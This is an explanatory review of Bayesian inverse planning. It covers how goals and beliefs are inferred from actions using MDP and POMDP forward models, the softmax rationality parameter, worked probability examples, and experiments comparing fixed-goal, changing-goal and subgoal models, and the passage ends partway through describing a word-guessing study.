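# Inferring other agents' hidden goals by Bayesian inverse planning

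## What inverse planning infers, and from what evidence

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for working out what someone wants and believes from what they do. It assumes that the person plans more or less sensibly, calculates how probable each candidate goal would make their behaviour, and favours the goals that make it more probable. Cognitive scientists developed it as a theory of how people understand one another. Computer scientists now also use it in programs designed to recognise their users' goals.

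*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates inverse planning with a student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks serve the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and on some days one is empty. From his door, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

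Most onlookers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably round the corner. Because the Mexican truck is nowhere in the scene, a simple rule such as "people want what they move towards" would never pick it. The rule would pick the Lebanese truck during the first half of the walk and the Korean truck during the second.

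Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) explain the reasoning in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. If the student had wanted Korean food most, he would have stopped at once. Since he walked on, he must have preferred one of the other two trucks and thought it likely enough to be there. When he finds the Lebanese truck and turns away, the onlooker can infer that he wanted the Mexican one. Much of the evidence is therefore what he could have done but didn't, and an onlooker can weigh it only by knowing the layout of the campus and what the student could see from each point. An onlooker can also use the student's behavior to learn about the campus. Someone who can't see the far spot but watches him go round the building and not return can conclude that a truck is parked there and that he likes it better than the Korean one.

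The student is the *actor*, the agent whose mental states are inferred from behaviour. The *observer* is the person or program watching the actor. A *goal* is a state of the world that the actor is trying to bring about, such as having a Mexican lunch. A single goal often leaves out too much, because the student ranks three lunches and would also rather not walk far. A *utility function* captures these preferences by giving each outcome a number, after subtracting for the effort of reaching it. A goal is the simplest case. A *belief* is the actor's estimate of the state of the world, with a probability for each possibility. The student might give 70% to the Mexican truck being behind the building, 20% to the Lebanese truck and 10% to an empty spot.

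To infer the student's tastes from his walk, the observer needs a *forward model*, an account of how goals, beliefs and surroundings produce actions. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) contrasts ordinary planning, which takes a goal and returns a plan, with inverse planning, which takes the plan and infers the goal. The observer begins with a *prior*, the probability of each combination of tastes and beliefs before the student moves. The forward model supplies the *likelihood*, the probability of the walk given a particular combination. Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of that combination after the walk is observed. The inference is a matter of degree, so the case for Mexican food gets stronger when the student rounds the building and stronger again when he turns back.

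The prior matters a good deal because behaviour nearly always has more than one explanation. Baker and colleagues imagine Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly thinks the library is open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed, and have needed the book so badly that a slim chance was worth the trip. A strong desire for the book and a weak belief that the library is open would produce the same walk as a weaker desire and a stronger belief, so an observer can't tell which explanation is right from the walk alone. Context can help, since the desperate explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If Harold is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

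### Two ways to model the actor's planning

Much of this work builds the forward model from a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP describes a planning problem by its states, the actions available in each state, the transitions between states, and the rewards or costs along the way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give golf as an example. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transitions reflect uncertainty about where the ball will land, and each stroke has a cost of one. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that picks the best action in each state. The actor in an MDP always knows which state it is in.

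The student cannot see behind the building, so his problem calls for a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a description of what the actor can perceive from each position. The actor now plans from a belief and revises it whenever he sees something new. Walking round the building can then be sensible, because the extra steps may lead to a better lunch. An MDP is the special case in which the actor can see everything, so an observer who relies on one cannot represent a false belief. That observer would assume the student knew all along where the Lebanese truck was, and would take his detour for a mistake.

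### The assumption of approximate rationality

Both models need an assumption about how well the actor plans before they can give the observer a likelihood. Inverse planning assumes that the actor is approximately rational, meaning that it forms sensible beliefs from what it sees and already knows, then uses efficient means to get what it wants. If people instead walked at random, they would be as likely to walk past a truck they love as one they hate, and the student's route would reveal nothing about his tastes.

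If the observer assumed that agents plan perfectly, one stray step could rule out the true goal. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe adopted a "soft" version of this assumption, which allows that agents often only come close to the best plan and occasionally do something unexpected. This is usually expressed with the softmax choice rule, under which better actions are more probable but poor ones remain possible. The observer also has to decide what "best" means, since one agent may want to reach the goal quickly, and another reliably or using few resources.

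The assumption that agents act rationally is older than the mathematics of inverse planning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name *intentional stance* to the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and finally what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. A person playing against a strong chess program has little hope of predicting its next move from its circuits, but can look for the best move on the board and expect the program to play it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, on Dennett's view, anything counts as an intentional system if assuming it is rational helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not it really has beliefs. Inverse planning uses the same assumption to work backwards from actions to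 the beliefs and desires behind them.

The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed an even simpler version. Their 1998 paper, *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describes an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumps over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After infants of nine and twelve months had grown used to this animation, the rectangle disappeared. The infants then looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a new, straight route, which suggests that the unnecessary jump surprised them.

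Csibra and Gergely propose that infants explain an action by relating it to a goal state and the physical constraints of the situation. A goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it within those constraints. They call this the *teleological stance*, and it need not involve any thought about minds. For example, saying that the chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side" mentions only a future state of affairs, while saying that it wanted to be on the other side mentions a desire. Csibra and Gergely think that infants start with the first kind of explanation, though they concede that their evidence cannot rule out that infants already attribute desires.

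If an observer assumes that an actor pursues its goal efficiently, any two of the action, the surroundings and the goal suggest the third. Csibra and Gergely describe these inferences in *Teleological understanding of actions*. An observer who knows the goal can predict how the actor will adjust when the surroundings change. An observer who sees the action and the surroundings can infer the goal, even if the actor has not finished or has failed. An observer who knows the action and the goal can infer hidden parts of the surroundings. For example, one-year-olds who see an agent jump on its way to a goal infer a barrier that is out of view. Efficiency depends on effort as well as distance, so a longer way round can be better than squeezing through a narrow gap.

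The teleological stance explains actions by the world as it is, so it fails when the actor has a false belief or is pretending. The student's walk makes sense only given the trucks he thought might be there, not the ones that were. Csibra and Gergely distinguish the intentional stance in the same way, requiring that an action be efficient in the world as the actor believes it to be. The two stances correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of forward model. Baker and colleagues used MDPs to formalise the teleological stance, in which the actor's beliefs match its surroundings. Including beliefs that could be wrong required POMDPs.

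### From an informal principle to a calculation

Csibra and Gergely's account was informal, and it made the infant's reasoning look rather like deduction. Baker and colleagues argued in their 2005 paper that deduction could not be enough, because many combinations of beliefs and desires are usually consistent with the same behaviour. An observer has to weigh how plausible a goal was beforehand against how well it explains what the actor did, and should grow more confident after seeing more of the behaviour. Baker and colleagues proposed the name "inverse planning" by analogy with the common saying that vision is inverse graphics, because graphics produces an image from a scene and vision has to recover the scene from the image.

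*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) developed the proposal as the claim that ordinary people represent others as planners solving MDPs. It credits Verma and Rao (2006) with a similar framework. The 2009 paper on action understanding gave the fullest statement of the approach for goals but left unknown beliefs for later work. Also in 2009, *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues) extended the approach to MDPs with several agents, where one agent's goal may be to help or obstruct another. *AutoToM* (2025), which presents a system for answering questions about mental states, still describes the method as inverting a model in which a rational agent's mental states produce its actions.

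*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the machine-learning problem of recovering a reward function, the step-by-step form of a utility function, from behaviour. Like inverse planning, it assumes an actor who maximises expected utility, which is why Baker and colleagues mention the two together. IRL usually works from many demonstrations, while inverse planning relies more on prior knowledge of the goals people tend to have, such as reaching a particular object, so an observer can draw a conclusion from a single walk.

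Classical *plan recognition*, a branch of artificial intelligence, matches an agent's actions to a library of known plans. Later versions added probabilities, but a designer had to specify how likely each action was under each goal, or estimate this from many past cases. An inverse planner computes these probabilities by planning, so it can handle a new wall across an agent's usual path, even if a plan library has no plan for getting around it.

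### Why cooperation needs an estimate of the goal

Ullman and colleagues point out that everyday social life depends heavily on quick judgments about what other people are trying to do. When someone reaches under a table, for example, recognising the movement as an attempt to pick up a pen means finding it intelligible, according to *Pro-social cognition*, and not just treating the pen as the place where the hand will stop. A bystander needs that understanding to know that nudging the pen closer would help. Similarly, an agent needs some estimate of what another wants before it can take account of it in sharing out a task or striking a bargain, and it needs that estimate just as much if it means to get in the other's way.

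Estimating another agent's beliefs also gives an observer more ways to influence what that agent does. Csibra and Gergely observe that someone who reasons only about goals and physical constraints can change another agent's behavior only by changing the constraints, for instance by blocking its path. Someone who also reasons about beliefs and desires can inform, promise or plead. A passer-by who saw the student walk past the Korean truck and guessed that he was hoping to find the Mexican truck could have spared him the trip by telling him it had not come that day.

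## Calculating a goal from a sequence of actions

Inverse planning calculates how probable each possible goal is, so an observer can judge how strong a guess about someone's goal is before acting on it. A small example shows the whole calculation. An actor stands midway along a line, with goal A three steps to the east and goal B three steps to the west. It can move one step east or west at a time, and each step carries a penalty of 1. It can see the whole line and keeps the same goal throughout, although an observer can also use a prior that lets goals change. The actor steps east, and the observer wants to know the probability that its goal is A.

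### The value of each action

The observer first lists the goals the actor might have. There are two here, but other lists can be longer and have more complex entries. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, for example, the observer watches an animated robot and a cube of cheese in a kitchen and considers 30 hypotheses, one for each combination of the cheese's goal, the robot's goal and the robot's attitude to the cheese.

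For every goal on the list, the observer then solves the actor's planning problem. The result is a value for each action, Q(s, a, g), which is the total reward the actor can expect if it is in state s, takes action a and then carries on towards goal g. When the only rewards are costs, Q is minus the expected total cost:

Q(s, a, g) = −C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, g)

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′, g) is the value of being in s′ for an actor with goal g. The sum runs over all the states the action might lead to. On the line, every step goes where the actor intends, so the sum has only one term.

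V(s, g) is the largest Q(s, a, g) among the actions available in s. Each quantity depends on the other, and *value iteration* is the standard way to compute both. It sets V to zero everywhere, applies the two definitions to every state, and repeats this with the new values until they stop changing. For goal A, the first pass gives −1 to every square except A itself, which stays at 0 because costs stop there. The second pass leaves the squares next to A at −1 and lowers the others to −2. The actor's starting square settles at −3 on the third pass, and the square to its west at −4 on the fourth.

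For an actor who wants A, a step east is therefore worth −1 − 2 = −3 and a step west is worth −1 − 4 = −5. For an actor who wants B, these values are reversed. A step toward the goal is worth 2 more than a step away from it, because a step away wastes one move and takes another to undo. This difference is the same from every square between the goals.

Baker and colleagues used the same scheme for the mazes in their 2009 experiments, with nine actions instead of two. A straight move cost 1 and a diagonal move √2. Standing still also cost 1, so the actor had a reason to keep going.

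### Turning values into probabilities

The softmax choice rule converts these values into the probability of each action:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over every action a′ available in s, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the actor picks the better action. If β = 1 and the actor wants A, it steps east with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), or 0.881, and west with probability 0.119.

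Franke and Degen explain in *The softmax function*, a tutorial on the rule, that only the differences between values affect the result, so adding 100 to every value would change nothing. If the values of two actions differ by d, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), an S-shaped curve that gets steeper as β rises. β is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of an action that is better by one unit. At β = 5, the actor would choose that action about 150 times as often as the alternative.

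A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the costs. If each step on the line cost 2 instead of 1, β = 0.5 would give the same behaviour as β = 1 does now. The term "temperature" is also used inconsistently. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), which applies the rule to the estimated cost of a plan, uses it for β. Other authors use it for 1/β, so that a higher temperature means more random choices.

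The figures above also assume that the actor will follow the best route after the current step. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) similarly bases the value of an action on the estimated cost of the shortest path that begins with it. In 2007, Baker and colleagues instead assumed that the actor would keep making occasional mistakes, and averaged over them. On an endless line at β = 1, this widens the gap in value between the right and wrong step from 2 to about 2.4, because a longer journey leaves more room for mistakes. The probability of the right step rises from 0.881 to 0.917. The rest of the example assumes the best route to keep the arithmetic simple.

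### From probabilities to a posterior

The probability of a whole sequence of actions under a goal is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | g) = P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

This is the likelihood of goal g, where a₁ to aₙ are the actions and s₁ to sₙ are the states in which the actor took them. The observer multiplies it by the prior P(g) and divides by the total for all the goals on the list:

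P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) = P(g) × P(a₁, …, aₙ | g) / Σ P(g′) × P(a₁, …, aₙ | g′)

Suppose the observer starts with a prior of 0.5 for each goal. After one step east, the numerator for A is 0.5 × 0.881 and the numerator for B is 0.5 × 0.119, so the posterior probability of A is 0.881. A second step east brings it to 0.982. The observer can reach the same figure by treating 0.881 as a new prior and applying Bayes' rule to the second step alone. The program in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* also updates the probability of every hypothesis after each action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

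Here 0.881 is both the probability that the actor steps east if it wants A and the probability that it wants A given that it stepped east. The two are equal only because the goals mirror each other and the priors are even. If the observer had initially thought B nine times as likely as A, one step east would raise the probability of A only to 0.45, and a second would raise it to 0.86.

The pattern is clearer in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, because multiplying probabilities then becomes adding:

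log-odds of A over B = prior log-odds + 2β × (steps east − steps west)

Each net step towards A adds 2β, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. The formula holds until the actor reaches a goal, where the costs stop and the values change.

### What β does to the inference

The table shows how the choice of β affects the conclusion from the same behaviour, again with even priors.

| β | Chance of a wrong step | Probability of A after one step east | Probability of A after two steps east |
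|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |

A higher β means the observer expects the actor to make fewer mistakes, so it infers more from each step. At β = 0, the actor moves at random, so its steps give no evidence about its goal. At β = 0.5, the observer needs two steps to become as confident as it would after one step at β = 1.

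Assuming a perfect planner means letting β grow without limit, and on the line a single mistaken step can then lead the observer to rule out every goal. Suppose an actor who wants A mistakenly takes one step west before walking east. The step west has probability zero under A, and the next step, east, has probability zero under B, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. At β = 1, the mistaken step followed by two steps east leaves the actor one net step east, and the posterior probability of A is 0.881.

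A very large but finite β avoids the division by zero, but it makes the observer far too confident partway through the sequence. At β = 10, the stumble alone would make the odds nearly 500 million to one in favour of B.

Baker and colleagues (2007) describe β as controlling how likely the actor is to leave the rational path "for unexplained reasons". How much goes unexplained depends partly on the explanations available to the observer. In the first of the 2009 experiments, people watched animated "aliens" move through a maze and judged where they were heading. A model that gave each alien a single fixed goal matched these judgments best at β = 0.5, because it had to treat detours as noise. Models that allowed a change of goal or an intermediate stop matched them best at β = 2.0 and 2.5, respectively.

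The best-fitting β also changed with the task. When Baker and colleagues showed people a finished path and asked them to judge the goal at an earlier moment, the best β for the model with changing goals fell from 2.0 to 0.5. They suggest this may be partly because the instructions told people that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. A fitted β is therefore a poor measure of how rational an actor is in general.

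The exact value of β may not matter much for roughly matching human judgments. In the 2007 version of the maze experiment, the correlation between people's ratings and the single-goal model stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 as Baker and colleagues varied β from 0.25 to 4. But a correlation can stay high even if the model is consistently too confident, so an observer who needs reliable probabilities still has to choose β carefully.

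### Which actions carry information

An action is evidence about the goal only if some goals make it more probable than others do. Suppose the actor on the line can also stand still, with a reward of −1. Waiting is worth −4 whichever goal the actor has, so its probability is the same under both, and by Bayes' rule the observer's estimate does not change. Movement can also be uninformative. If B were six steps to the east instead of three to the west, every step as far as A would be equally probable under either goal. The observer would learn nothing about the goal until the actor reached A and either stopped or walked on.

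An action can be a good move towards two goals and still be stronger evidence for one of them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game-show contestant, Alice, who is trying to reach one of three trophies. The gold trophy is five steps east of her, the silver is three steps south of her, and the bronze is five steps west of the silver. Alice steps south, which begins a shortest route to the silver and also a shortest route to the bronze.

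If Alice can move in four directions and β = 1, the formulas above give that step a probability of 0.711 if she wants silver, 0.440 if she wants bronze and 0.096 if she wants gold. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.57 for silver, 0.35 for bronze and 0.08 for gold. Silver is the most probable goal because south is the only good first move towards it, whereas someone heading for bronze could just as well have started west.

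Obstacles similarly provide evidence about a goal because they change what else the actor could have done. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, a wall rises from the bottom edge, with goal A in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. The alien starts on the left and goes round the top of the wall. If the wall is solid, the alien has to go that way for either goal, and people rated A and B about equally likely. If the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B could have taken a short cut. People who saw the alien go round a wall with a gap rated B noticeably less likely, although the path was the same.

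This evidence can be strong. Suppose the route over the top takes 10 steps to A and 12 to B, while the route through the gap takes 12 steps to A and 8 to B. If we treat the decision as a single choice between the two routes at β = 1, an actor who wants A goes over the top with probability 0.881. An actor who wants B does so with probability 0.018, because that route is four steps longer. Starting from even priors, seeing the actor go over the top raises the probability that it wants A to 0.98. Without the gap, the actor would have to go over the top to reach either goal, so both route probabilities would be 1 and the same path would leave the probability of A at 0.5.

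### Predicting what the actor will do next

An observer often wants to know the actor's goal in order to predict its next move. It could pick the likeliest goal and predict as if that were certain, but this ignores the chance of being wrong. The rules of probability give a better answer. The probability of a future action a′ is the sum, over all the goals, of the probability that the actor has that goal and takes that action. Once the observer fixes the goal and the current state s, the earlier steps have no further bearing on the next one, so the formula becomes:

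P(a′ | past actions) = Σ P(a′ | s, g) × P(g | past actions)

To predict the next action, the observer averages the probabilities under each goal, weighted by the posterior. After one step east at β = 1, the probability of another step east is 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119, or 0.79. After two steps east, it is 0.867. An observer who assumed that the goal was A would have predicted 0.881 both times. The averaged prediction approaches 0.881 as the observer becomes surer that the goal is A, but it can't exceed 0.881, because even an actor who certainly wants A sometimes steps the wrong way.

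The same formula works in situations the observer has never seen. Suppose that after the actor takes two steps east, somebody swaps the two goals, putting A in the west, and the actor sees the swap. The observer keeps its posterior, plans again for the new layout and predicts a step west with probability 0.867. A rule that people keep moving in the same direction would predict east. Baker and colleagues used this kind of averaging to model how people predicted an alien's path from a new starting point after watching its earlier journeys.

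### Why the softmax rule

The softmax rule is appealing partly because it needs only the values that planning already supplies and one extra number, β, and because it turns small differences in those values into small differences in belief. Planning takes most of the computation, since the observer has to do it for every goal, and later researchers have put much of their effort into faster algorithms for it.

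*LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour for robotics, traces the softmax rule to an axiom about choice proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce. The axiom implies that people choose each option with a probability proportional to some positive measure of its desirability. Taking exp(βQ) as that measure gives the rule. The options can be single steps, as on the line, or whole paths.

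*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows why the measure should be an exponential. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference d between their values, whatever other actions are available, and call this ratio ψ(d). Take three actions, where the first and second differ in value by d₁ and the second and third by d₂. The ratio of the first to the third is the product of the other two ratios, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂). If better actions are always more probable, only an exponential function, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero, satisfies this equation. Pitis's argument is about how an agent *should* choose, so it can't show that people choose this way.

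A different justification for the softmax rule comes from maximum-entropy models, which assume as little as possible beyond what the observer knows. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Franke and Degen imagine Alex, who has three options with scores of 0, 1 and 1, and who averages 0.75 over many choices. Of the probabilities that give this average, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 have the highest entropy, and the softmax rule gives the same values at β of about 0.41. Probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would also give the right average, but nothing in the scores explains why Alex would avoid the third option. In general, if an observer knows the scores and the average score an actor achieves, the softmax rule gives the most spread-out probabilities that fit.

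Pitis equivalently describes softmax probabilities as those that maximise expected value plus 1/β times the entropy, as if the actor placed some value on varied choices. If the actor also counts this entropy bonus when it plans ahead, V changes from the largest Q to (1/β) × log Σ exp(βQ). This *soft* value approaches the ordinary one as β grows.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another interpretation, in which the actor must spend energy to find the best option, and its mistakes come from stopping the search early. So several different accounts of the actor lead to the same formula, and an observer can use it without deciding which is true.

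The softmax rule still relies on the assumptions that worse mistakes are rarer and that equally bad mistakes are equally likely. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) includes a different kind of error, in which the actor has a fixed probability of taking a random action instead of the one it intended, however bad the result.

Franke and Degen describe one process that would produce softmax choices exactly. At each decision, the actor misjudges the value of every option by a random amount and then picks the option that looks best. The errors must follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because normally distributed errors would give a different formula. The errors must also be independent across options and decisions. An actor who wants A and has just stepped west by mistake is therefore no more likely than before to step west again, so the process leaves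 out systematic errors such as misremembering where A is.

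## Goals that change, have parts or are not on the list

If the observer leaves a goal off the list of possible goals, its prior is zero, and Bayes' rule keeps its posterior at zero whatever the actor does. The probabilities of the listed goals still sum to one, even if none of those goals is right. Choosing a prior therefore means making assumptions about what kinds of goal people have, how long those goals last and whether they have parts.

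Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down the street when she suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to wherever she is going, she may have changed her mind about her destination, or she may have dropped off a letter and be rushing to her next errand. An observer who assumes that everyone pursues a single fixed goal can reach only the first explanation.

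### Four models of what a goal can be

Baker and colleagues built a model around each explanation. The fixed-goal model (M1) assumes the actor keeps one goal until reaching it, and treats any detour as noise. The changing-goal model (M2) adds a probability, γ, that the goal changes after any action. The subgoal model (M3) allows a stop on the way to the final goal, and a parameter κ sets the prior probability of such a stop.

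They compared these with a rule of thumb (H) based only on the latest movement, by which the actor's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. H is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, because if the goal is redrawn after every action, earlier actions give no evidence about the current goal.

The line from the previous section, with A to the east and B to the west, shows how the models differ. The priors are again even and β = 1. Suppose that after each action the actor picks a new goal at random with probability γ, possibly the same one again, and always plans as if its current goal will last. Before using each new action, the observer moves its estimate part of the way back to the prior:

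P(A now) = (1 − γ) × P(A before) + γ × 0.5

It then applies Bayes' rule as usual. The table gives the probability that the actor currently wants A.

| Actions | Fixed goal | Changing goal, γ = 0.25 | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, east, wait | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| East, east, west | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| East, east, west, west | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Waiting is equally probable under both goals, so when the actor waits, the latest-move rule discards the evidence from the two steps east. The fixed-goal model gives early and late steps equal weight, so after two steps each way it returns to even odds, although the actor now seems to have turned round and to be heading for B. The changing-goal model keeps the evidence from the early steps until newer ones contradict it.

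### Judging a goal in the middle of a path

In Baker and colleagues' first alien experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, another 16 people watched 95 animations with longer paths and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, which tested subgoals, people predicted a new route. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings, cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

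| Model | Goal at the end of the path shown | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, a rule with no memory did almost as well as the best model. In most of the 99 animations, the alien headed fairly directly for one goal, so its latest step and its whole path suggested the same goal and all four models gave similar answers. The correlation over all the animations mostly reflects these easy cases.

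The useful trials are those in which the whole path favors one goal but the latest step is ambiguous. Some come from the mazes described earlier, in which an alien passed up a gap in the wall, giving early evidence against goal B. By the tenth step, its latest move fit A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the three models that use earlier steps predicted, while the latest-move rule gave the two goals about equal ratings.

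On the next step, some of these aliens turned clearly towards B. People's judgements switched to B at once, and so did the latest-move rule's predictions. The fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier evidence, and the subgoal model shifted only slightly towards B. Only the changing-goal model matched people on both steps. Trials of this kind account for all of the latest-move rule's large errors and most of the large errors of the fixed-goal and subgoal models. They are therefore much better evidence for goal switching than the 0.01 difference in overall correlation.

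Part of the second experiment's seemingly more decisive result follows from its design. The fixed-goal and subgoal models explain the whole path by one final goal, so they have to give the same answer for every point along it. They therefore can't match people who give different answers for different points, and asking what the alien had in mind at a marked moment tends to encourage such answers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have made people more likely to infer changes of goal. The best-fitting γ was 0.65, compared with 0.25 in the first experiment.

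High correlations on these mazes show that people's judgments respond to walls, gaps and routes not taken roughly as inverse planning predicts. They are weaker evidence of how any individual reasons. If half the participants were sure of A and half were sure of B, the average would match an undecided model even though no participant was undecided. The experiment also gave participants much of the prior, because the instructions described the aliens as intelligent and letters marked the goals. Baker and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the same goal representations explain judgments outside such tasks.

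### When a detour is a stop

A long enough list of subgoals, one for every turn, can explain any path perfectly. If a colleague walks home by a slightly crooked route, an observer could suppose that she meant to visit each corner on the way. The subgoal model avoids such explanations because it spreads the prior probability of a subgoal over every square in the maze, so any particular square gets very little.

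Suppose the observer gives a simple goal a prior of 0.9 and a stop at one particular square a prior of 0.001. The actor then takes a four-step detour through that square. If the observer treats this as a single choice between two routes at β = 1, the detour has a probability of 0.018 if the actor has a simple goal, and close to 1 if it means to stop there. After one such journey, the simple goal is still about 16 times as probable as the stop. After a second, the stop is about 3 times as probable as the simple goal, and after a third, about 190 times. With a longer detour, the observer would need fewer journeys to favour the stop.

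Baker and colleagues tested both effects in their third experiment. They showed 23 people up to four journeys by the same alien, then asked whether it would go directly to the goal from a new starting point or pass through the possible stop. People predicted the indirect route when the earlier journeys had detoured through the same square, and did so more strongly after several journeys or a larger detour. When a wall forced the alien through that square, people did not infer a stop there, because that route was already the shortest.

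The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, which explains its correlation of about zero. The changing-goal model could explain an apparent stop only as a change of mind, so it predicted more changes of mind. Baker and colleagues had to extend this model before it could predict one journey from another.

Different models matched participants' judgments best in different experiments, which is awkward. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer what type of goal an actor has as well as which goal it is. They calculated the probability of all the alien paths in each experiment under each model. The paths were most probable under the changing-goal model in the first two experiments and under the subgoal model in the third, and these were also the models that matched participants best. This is a reasonable account of how people might choose a prior, but it was proposed after the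 results were known, and the paths in the third experiment were drawn to suggest subgoals.

### Desires written as programs

Many desires can't be described as a single optional stop. A person may want either coffee or tea, both coffee and milk in any order, or a bath only after exercise. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) represents such desires as small programs that combine simple goals with *and*, *or* and *then*, and gives shorter programs a higher prior.

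In their model, a desire produces a set of intentions, which are the ordered lists of goals that would satisfy it. "Either coffee and milk, or tea, and then a scone" allows three: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, and milk then coffee then scone. The actor tends to choose the intention with the best balance of reward and effort, then carries it out efficiently.

This middle step helps the observer distinguish desires that the same behaviour would satisfy. Suppose an agent visits A and then C, though the route in the opposite order was just as short. The desire "A then C" allows only the order observed, while an agent with the desire "A and C" would choose that order half the time. The programs for the two desires are equally long, so the observer should favour "A then C" by two to one. If the agent does the same the next day, the odds rise to four to one.

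Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 people 19 of these scenes, each covering one or two days, and asked them to rate three possible desires for each scene. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92. A version that accepted any desire consistent with the behaviour, and then favoured the shortest, reached 0.80. It did not predict the growing preference for "A then C" because it left out the other ways the agent could have satisfied the desire.

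The confidence interval for the difference between the models is 0.009 to 0.18, so the advantage could be very small. The three desires that people were given were also the ones the full model had ranked highest. The experiment therefore tests how people weigh the model's candidates, but it can't reveal other desires that people would have thought of themselves.

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) go much further and represent goals as Python programs, for a robot that has to learn a task from one to three demonstrations. A goal might be to put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. This goal still makes sense in a kitchen with different utensils. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes programs. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that program were the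 true intention.

A demanding goal also scores higher if the demonstration would rarely have met it by accident. Someone who only wanted a mug on a coaster could tilt it along the way, so a mug that stays upright throughout suggests that keeping it upright was part of the goal. After one demonstration, the system's success rate with new objects and layouts was 34 percentage points higher than that of comparison systems without this kind of scoring, and after three it was 28 points higher. A robot can succeed with a program that isn't quite what the demonstrator meant, so Zandonati and colleagues measure whether the program is correct separately from whether the robot succeeds.

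### Thinking of the goal in the first place

When goals can be arbitrary programs, or even English words, an observer can't compute a plan for each one. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* proposes that people use the actor's progress to come up with a few candidate goals, then discard those that would make its actions irrational. The paper tests this with a game called Block Words, in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words.

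Suppose the player puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*. An observer might guess "pink", because it completes the letters already stacked. Then the player puts *t* on top of *p*. "Pink" still completes "ink", so an observer who only completes partial words keeps the guess. But covering a block that the player needs would be a poor way to spell "pink", so an observer who also considers the player's planning drops it.

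After each move, the paper's model generates new words from common letter sequences, scores them and its earlier guesses by inverse planning, and keeps a small number. The study compared the model with guessing from letter sequences alone and with exact inference over every word the blocks could spell. One hundred people took part, each watching 8 of 16 scenarios and typing as many guesses as they liked.

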